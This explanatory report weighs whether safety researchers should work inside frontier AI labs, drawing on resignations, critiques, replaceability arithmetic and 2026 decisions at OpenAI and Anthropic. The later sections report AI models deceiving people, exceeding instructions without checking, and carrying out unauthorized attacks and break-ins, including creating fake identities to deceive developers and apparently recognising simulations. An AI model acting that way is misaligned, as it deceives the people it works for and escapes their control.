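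A lab can set an example for its rivals only if it keeps up with them, and Shaya Zarkesh thinks this is where the strategy goes wrong. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before writing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. In the letter, Zarkesh (2026) argues that people who believe their own lab is the most responsible have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can then justify almost anything that does so. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing toward AI that improves itself as desirable. The caution Anthropic described in 2023 fits the earlier part of his account.

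Zarkesh praises Anthropic's alignment research, its work with politicians and its recent sacrifices, including the delay to its next model's training, and he accuses no one of bad faith. But he believes the company has sped up the race by advancing the frontier, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and giving Chinese developers strong models to imitate. He does not measure these effects, and one former employee cannot know how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

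### Would AI slow down if worried people left?

Karnofsky told Wiblin that he thinks the world would be worse off overall if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies. He expects that their absence would cause only "a slight slowing down," though he would welcome it. Critics often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off slowing down together but each has a reason to keep going, and they see joining a lab as becoming part of the problem. Karnofsky says this explains almost nothing about AI, because too many of the people racing do not want to slow down. Some do not believe in the risks, and some may not care. In his view, if Anthropic quit, its competitors would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit.

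This argument is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's hope that rivals will copy a careful lab. If they respond so little to what Anthropic does, it is not obvious why its example would improve them. He can answer that companies will copy a safeguard that demands little of them but will not give up a race they want to win. That is plausible, but it again means he can expect the labs to adopt only safety measures that demand little.

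His claim about rivals also dates from July 2025, and those rivals have since said very different things. By October 2026, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for "pacing," or slowing AI progress so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both spoke to the UN Security Council about the need to slow down. OpenAI also decided to publish a closely guarded measure of how well its models predict text. Zarkesh regards this as a real gesture of good faith because labs could use the measure to agree on a pace, although he notes that a limit based on it might suit OpenAI. He worries that Anthropic will not trust such offers. Anthropic's staff have a reason to keep thinking badly of rivals, because their own part in the race is harder to justify if those rivals look better.

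A company gives up very little by signing a petition or giving a speech, so this evidence does not refute Karnofsky. Carlsmith had also already answered part of the objection. He argues that people have no duty to quit alone while other companies are determined to continue regardless, even if they want to act the way everyone in the race should act. But he supports a global agreement that would stop all the companies, and thinks Anthropic should be ready to join one.

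### Working through replaceability

Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do a person's work if that person left or never joined. It can decide whether taking a job at a lab does good or harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher's safety work would reduce risk by 10 units inside a lab and 6 outside it. Their presence at the lab would also do 5 units of harm by speeding up the race, perhaps by improving the lab's products or reputation. If they count all of that harm, the job is worth 5 units, less than the work outside. But if someone else would take the job and cause most of the harm anyway, the researcher should count only the rest, which makes the job worth more than 7.5 units.

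If there is an 80% chance that the lab would find a replacement, the researcher is responsible for 20% of the harm, or 1 unit. The net gain from working inside is 10 - 6 - 1 = 3. If the chance of replacement is 10%, they are responsible for 4.5 units and the net gain is 10 - 6 - 4.5 = -0.5, so they should work elsewhere. The two options are equally good when the chance is 20%.

This calculation favors working inside by assuming that the replacement would speed up the race just as much but do no useful safety work. That may be roughly true of a capabilities job that goes to someone with no interest in safety. On a safety team, though, the replacement would probably be another safety researcher. If that person did safety work worth 5 units, an 80% chance of replacement would mean that 4 of those units would have happened anyway, turning the gain of 3 into a loss of 1.

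Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and they differ from job to job. Someone who tests models for deception may speed up the race far less than someone who builds training infrastructure, as Zarkesh did. Karnofsky's view implies that replacement is likely, at least for work that makes models more capable. The value of outside work matters just as much, and if that value rose from 6 to 9 in the original example, the gain at 80% replacement would disappear.

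### The case for leaving

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, is trying to raise the value of work outside the labs. In October 2026, he appealed directly to the labs' researchers, some of whom he had trained, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He said he had spent years playing down the dangers because he loved his work, and suggested that they might be doing the same. He thinks safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and that their aims sometimes conflict with the company's main goal of shipping the next model. He rejects the idea that each lab must win because only it can be trusted, and says that none of them is ready to build AI safely.

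Bengio concedes that insiders have "vastly more information and resources" than the public to change things for the better. He also has an interest in their leaving, which gives him a reason to play down what they can achieve inside a lab. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he tells readers that it needs people like them. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. His advice is therefore more practical than it would have been a few years earlier, because a researcher who quits now has a better-funded place to go. But for someone who wants to know why the labs' models misbehave, LawZero cannot replace access to those models.

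Some people may stay for reasons that have little to do with a theory of how their work will make AI safer. Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, describing an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who had accepted the AI race and tried to do their own part as safely as they could.

In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, Raymond Douglas (2026) distinguishes an inside game, in which people build trust with a lab and look for compromises, from an outside game of public pressure. He thinks AI safety needs both, but that money, status and career prospects draw too many people toward the inside game. By his account, the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), once used one of its largest grants to get a seat on OpenAI's board and has never directly funded campaigns for a pause. He says young researchers prize mentors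 from the labs and hold back from criticizing them. He expects donations from Anthropic employees and the OpenAI Foundation to make the imbalance worse. Much of this is his own impression of a small community, but the funder's choices are easier to check. Two of his examples, Karnofsky and Carlsmith, moved from Coefficient Giving to Anthropic.

Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith acknowledged that the company might be absorbing too much of the field's talent, which could make people think alike and discourage them from criticizing it. He joined anyway because he judged that this particular job suited him better there than anywhere else. If many people make similar choices, each sensible on its own, too few may remain outside to put pressure on the labs.

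## What do departures and the labs' own decisions show?

When safety staff quit a frontier lab, they sometimes tell the public how the company treated their work. Readers can check these accounts against the company's decisions, particularly those where putting safety first would have cost it money. OpenAI provided both kinds of evidence in 2024.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over the four years.

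Sutskever and Leike both announced in May 2024 that they were leaving OpenAI. Sutskever, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman the previous November, said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI safely. A month later he started his own AI company, Safe Superintelligence. Leike, by contrast, wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work into other research groups.

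Fortune reported the same month that the team had never come close to getting its 20%. People familiar with the team told the magazine that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. The promise was ambiguous, since OpenAI could have meant a steady share each year or most of it near the end. It was also less generous than it sounded, because a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023 would become a small part of its total as the company grew. Leike's complaint and Fortune's report support each other, although they may rely on some of the same people.

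Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. He and Greg Brockman then wrote that they would accept later releases if OpenAI needed more time to meet its safety standard.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that departures that year had left about 16. He thought people had given up independently. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record. Kokotajlo's count is one former employee's estimate, and it is not obvious who belongs in the 30. Still, if ordinary turnover were a fifth of staff per year, a group of 30 would lose about six people, not about 14.

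People leaving OpenAI in those years also had a financial reason to keep quiet, so their silence is not evidence that they were content. Vox reported in May 2024 that the company asked them to sign an agreement never to criticize it or mention that the agreement existed. If they refused, they could lose their vested equity, meaning the stake they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he believed it would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had Altman's signature. Within days, OpenAI dropped the provision and released most former employees from their promise not to criticize the company.

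### Resignations in 2026

Until 2026, most public criticism from departing staff concerned OpenAI. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned on February 9 and planned to study poetry, according to *AI researchers resign from Anthropic and OpenAI citing safety concerns*. He wrote that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and other crises. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) quotes his complaint about constant "pressures to set aside what matters most." The complaint is too general to connect with any particular decision. OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned the same week, on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT.

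Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. He thinks competition makes every frontier lab spend too little on safety, because they would lose too much by falling behind. He also worries that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. He wants companies to report more of their accidents and near misses, and he hopes METR can show that independent checks are possible. He says many of his former colleagues feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

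Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8 attracted far more attention, though his job was to make models more capable. According to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026), he had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. But according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), Coxon distinguished between them. He thought OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they trusted no one else to get there first.

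Coxon said he was leaving the industry. He told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He had kept his shares in OpenAI, so he had no financial reason to praise Anthropic. Gonzales (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits* that he still called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" of the two and did not think it was cutting corners on safety. He feared that the race would force it to do so later.

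An outside assessment gives a similar picture. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C in its summer 2026 safety index. Both got a D+ for their handling of existential risk.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI soon afterward. He had spent three and a half years there and led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He explained his reasons in The Atlantic on October 3. Robinson argued that OpenAI's method of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures," as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him. He thought the failures were growing as models became more capable, and he wanted labs to work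 as rigorously as nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

### How far to trust people who leave

Former employees can usually speak more freely than current ones, but they are also the ones who disagreed with the lab most, since someone who thinks the safety team is doing well has no reason to resign and write about it. So it is useful to compare their accounts with those of their former colleagues.

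Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly backed Coxon while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right about what the staff believe and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He thought the risk from current models was low. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that more senior employees are more worried. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

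Their posts weaken the claim that jobs and shares keep employees silent, at least at Anthropic. They also support the structural critique on a more important point, since Marks explained the race much as the critics do. However, neither man said the safety work was pointless, and nor did Coxon. As The Next Web points out, Coxon complained that the work could not withstand the pressure on the company.

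The number of resignations is much weaker evidence than their content. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, according to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). If one in ten left in a year, a handful of public resignations among more than 500 departures would be unremarkable. Showing that safety staff are giving up on a company would require comparing their departure rate with that of its other researchers. Kokotajlo's estimate for OpenAI comes closest, but it doesn't include this comparison.

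Where people go after leaving a lab is some evidence of what they objected to. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI, so he evidently believed that a for-profit lab with different priorities could do serious safety work. His move suggests that the problem was OpenAI's management. But Coxon thinks no company can responsibly build superhuman AI without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, and the resignations of Benton and Coxon from the lab with the better reputation suggest a problem that the labs share. These are only a few people, and Benton's new employer depends on labs' cooperation for much of its work.

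Anthropic has changed since Leike joined it. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to maintain its concern for safety as it grew. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps set safety benchmarks for AI companies, told her that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to "get everyone killed." Adler never worked at Anthropic and was relaying the views of unnamed people, but his account shows how far the company's standing has fallen with some of its former allies. Anthropic says it is still showing that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially.

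### Anthropic's pledge to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary rules meant to make its safeguards keep pace with its models. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the policy's pledge to halt development if the company could not control the risks. According to The Straits Times, it argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make everyone less safe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described the change as the removal of a "core safety commitment."

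The company's argument is reasonable up to a point, and a promise the company would break under pressure could give the public false comfort. But competition was the reason for making the pledge. A company needs to set a rule in advance because it will have strong reasons to carry on when the time comes to stop. Anthropic dropped the rule as its models were becoming much more capable, which is roughly what the senior employee quoted by Garrison Lovely had predicted for voluntary commitments.

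Amodei (2026) still says, in a parenthesis in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a much weaker promise than the old one, which required Anthropic to halt if it could not control the risks of its own models.

In October, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed nine complaints about Anthropic, including the dropped pledge, its deals for $500 billion of computing power, its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for its models' break-ins. Anthropic later walked the letter back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei answered Calvin at length. Amodei admitted that Anthropic could have handled some of these matters better, including the letter, but defended the policy change as necessary flexibility.

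Amodei made his own list of choices that he said had lost Anthropic money or political favor. They included delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, clashing with the US Department of War, and supporting a California law on AI safety, SB 53, when regulation was unpopular. Mowshowitz agrees about the losses but thinks that in several cases Anthropic was less free to choose than it appeared to the public.

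The most useful example on Amodei's list is Anthropic's strict biological safeguards. The company tested how much its models could help someone doing dangerous biological work, and the results were worrying. It also caught and blocked what may have been attempts to use its models for bioweapons. It then kept strong safeguards even though, by Amodei's account, they were very costly commercially. If he is right, the company gave up sales because of what its safety researchers found, for safeguards that customers had no reason to ask for.

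### OpenAI's decision on Astra 6.1

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was too deceptive and too prone to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them.

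Scrapping Astra 6.1 was expensive and badly timed for OpenAI. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the company's annual developer conference was the next day and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson doubts that the decision was a publicity stunt, because investors had begun to react badly to news about unsafe models. OpenAI lost time and sales, but it kept the base model and said it would build later versions on it, so it could still use much of what it had paid for.

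The reason for the decision clearly came from safety work, since the model had done badly on alignment tests. It is less clear whether safety staff could have stopped the release if the company's leaders had wanted to go ahead. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can block a release, but Jackson credits the decision only to OpenAI as a whole. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons not to release the model. Customers don't want a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, and the company was already under scrutiny for its agents' break-ins.

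OpenAI had also released a troubling model that met its safety bar. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For instance, it had created fake identities to deceive software developers. Astra often seemed to know it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Jackson thinks OpenAI deserves credit for scrapping Astra's successor but still considers it reckless to leave such decisions to private companies, because the next company may choose differently.

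OpenAI had also halted training for two weeks in August while it investigated its models' unauthorized actions, then resumed under tighter controls. It later told reporters that on August 28 it had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. The August halt is weaker evidence of a commitment to safety than the decision not to release Astra 6.1, because any company whose agents had just hacked another business would have to respond.

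### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic's most recent decision was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei announced the delay, which did not follow an accident, on November 30, 2026. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in capabilities research, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

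Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Share prices move for many reasons, but they would hardly have risen that much if investors had thought the delay ruinous. Anthropic had also already raised its money by listing on the stock market less than two weeks earlier. Karpf had remarked in September, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei was not worried enough about AI to postpone the listing.

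Readers of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) disagreed about how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. One wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another pointed out that OpenAI had slowed down by about as much that autumn because of its own safety problems, which would mean Anthropic lost little ground to it. The same reader thought Anthropic was making other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

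The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, modeled the effect of the six-week delay. Its median estimate is that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two to three days later, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime, according to Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. He expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. It could postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development.

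These numbers depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI will speed up AI research, and Lifland's group favors a much longer pause. They also measure only one possible benefit. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model much harder to steal, the world may be safer even though dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon. But the delay has done little to slow the company. METR estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, even a year with six idle weeks would bring considerably more progress than the previous year.

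It is not clear how far safety staff caused the delay. In announcing it, Amodei wrote only that "we" had decided to require a higher standard. Six days earlier, Mills (2026) had reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources, that staff at both labs doubted whether some unreleased models were safe to release. Those doubts may have influenced Amodei, but so may the prospect of new laws or the risk that another government would steal the model.

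Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Extending it would be stronger evidence than the first six weeks of the delay, especially if OpenAI had resumed full-speed training by then.
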